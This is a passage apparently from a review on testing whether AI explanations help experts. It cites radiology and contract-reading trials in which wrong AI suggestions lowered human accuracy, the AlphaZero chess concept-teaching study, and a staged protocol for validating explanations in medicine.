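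Trials need to include a sufficient number of deliberate errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent and the least experienced readers' from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. An explanation that prevented even part of this loss of accuracy would be valuable.

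Ordinary heat maps apparently do not help experts reject a model's wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and heat maps did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. Only six of the 51 studies in their review tested safety explicitly. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit had doctors compare alternatives, by showing them similar past cases or evidence for and against a diagnosis.

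### Few suitable tests for text

Realistic trials are even harder to arrange for language. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, checked 53 datasets that researchers use for explanations of language models. A suitable dataset had to meet four conditions:

- Someone would act on the model's output.
- The inputs are ones that a model could receive in real use.
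- The task takes people effort, or they do it badly.
- Mistakes have more than trivial consequences.

One fact-checking dataset failed because its inputs include a professional fact-checker's report on the claim, which would not exist for a new claim. Seventeen datasets met the first three conditions and six met all four. Two of those six had faulty data. The remaining four cover medical evidence, scientific claims, contracts and Indian court cases.

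The model must also be good enough to be worth consulting but not so good that nobody needs to check it. The medical dataset failed this requirement in 2024 because the model was too weak. Current models are far stronger, so the dataset may now qualify, but some of the other tasks may have become too easy.

Jin and colleagues cite the finding about four datasets and say that the FIX benchmark aims to ground evaluation in real applications, but FIX's scores involve no users. Its Reddit comments would also fail the condition about effort, since anyone can read one in seconds. T-FIX added written explanations and used expert interviews to check the grading. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) comes closer to real use. Eight physicians from two epilepsy departments read ten reports based on real patients' letters, explained their own diagnoses,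 and then assessed three kinds of AI-generated explanation for each.

Chaleshtori and colleagues ran their own trial on contracts, with 35 to 40 participants in each condition. People with a background in law or administration had seven minutes to decide whether a statement agreed with a non-disclosure agreement. They could see the model's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw the most important words highlighted. In every condition they did worse than the model alone.

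With highlights, people's accuracy rose from 84 to 87 per cent in the cases that the model got right, but fell from 27 to 15 per cent in the cases that it got wrong. The drop was measured on far fewer cases, but the radiologists showed the same pattern.

The answer key can also be wrong, especially for hard cases. In a follow-up where participants saw only contracts that the model had misjudged, one of the researchers rechecked 29 answers and changed 11 of the official labels, which raised the participants' F1 score on those 29 from 34.9 to 79.4 per cent. A trial with deliberate errors could badly misjudge its experts if nobody checks the answer key.

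### The objection from discovery

Alignment scores are higher for groups that match what experts already know, so a real sign of disease that no radiologist had noticed would score close to 0. A researcher who discarded every low-scoring group would lose the results that could teach experts something new.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether experts can learn concepts found in a model's activations. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human games and plays better than any person. They searched its activations for sparse directions that lead to a plan, a deliberate series of moves. They kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and helped another program choose AlphaZero's moves.

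They had also used familiar chess themes to check that the directions affected play. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the direction for a theme made it solve more puzzles of that theme. This tests faithfulness without masking the input, although pushing activations too far can create states the network would never reach by itself.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles for three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreats, because the advanced pawn is a weakness it can exploit later. The grandmaster who tried this puzzle had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the idea.

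| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Together, the four experts solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. All four improved, one of them by a single puzzle. The two sets contained different puzzles, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty may have varied. There was also no comparison group that attempted both sets without the lesson. The result makes it plausible that experts can learn a machine's concepts, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning.

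The example also doesn't transfer easily to medicine. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is much easier to check there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. They counted an answer as right if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is reasonable because AlphaZero is stronger than any grandmaster. A hospital that used the same design for the pneumonia model would count radiologists as improved for learning to look for the marker.

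A feature that predicts the disease in the data at hand, but that experts don't recognise, may be a discovery or a shortcut. It therefore needs its own validation before any doctor uses it. Its link with the disease should hold in other hospitals, with other machines and in later patients. For example, a marker printed on some X-rays may predict pneumonia in the original data, but it would not distinguish patients with pneumonia at a hospital that prints it on every X-ray.

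### A sequence of tests

Ud Din and colleagues sort the studies in their review by how close they come to real use. Twenty-one of the 51 stop at visual checks or opinion surveys, without measuring any decisions. An evaluator can go further by starting with the cheap tests and asking for more of the experts' time only when an explanation passes:

1. Ask specialists who did not help to design the method to judge the extracted groups. Mix in random groups of similar size and outlines by another specialist, without revealing which are which. Stop if they can't tell the extracted groups from the random ones, unless the aim is discovery. In that case, keep the unfamiliar groups for step 3.
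2. Remove and restore every group, including the leftover one, with at least two kinds of filling. Compare the effects with those of random areas of the same size. Drop the explanation if its top groups matter no more than random areas. If the prediction depends on something like the hospital marker, withdraw the model as well.
3. Test any unfamiliar feature on patients from other hospitals. Stop if its link with the disease disappears there.
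4. Randomly assign specialists to see the prediction alone or the prediction with the explanation. Include many wrong predictions and recheck the answer key. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, which shows both the errors that the AI corrected and those it caused. Stop if the explanation doesn't improve decisions, or if specialists accept more wrong predictions with it.
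5. Try the system on a small scale in ordinary practice, and track patients' outcomes and the staff's workload. In one such study in the review, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heat maps for suspected COVID-19 and did not change their diagnoses. Stop if the benefit from the trial disappears, or if patients do worse.
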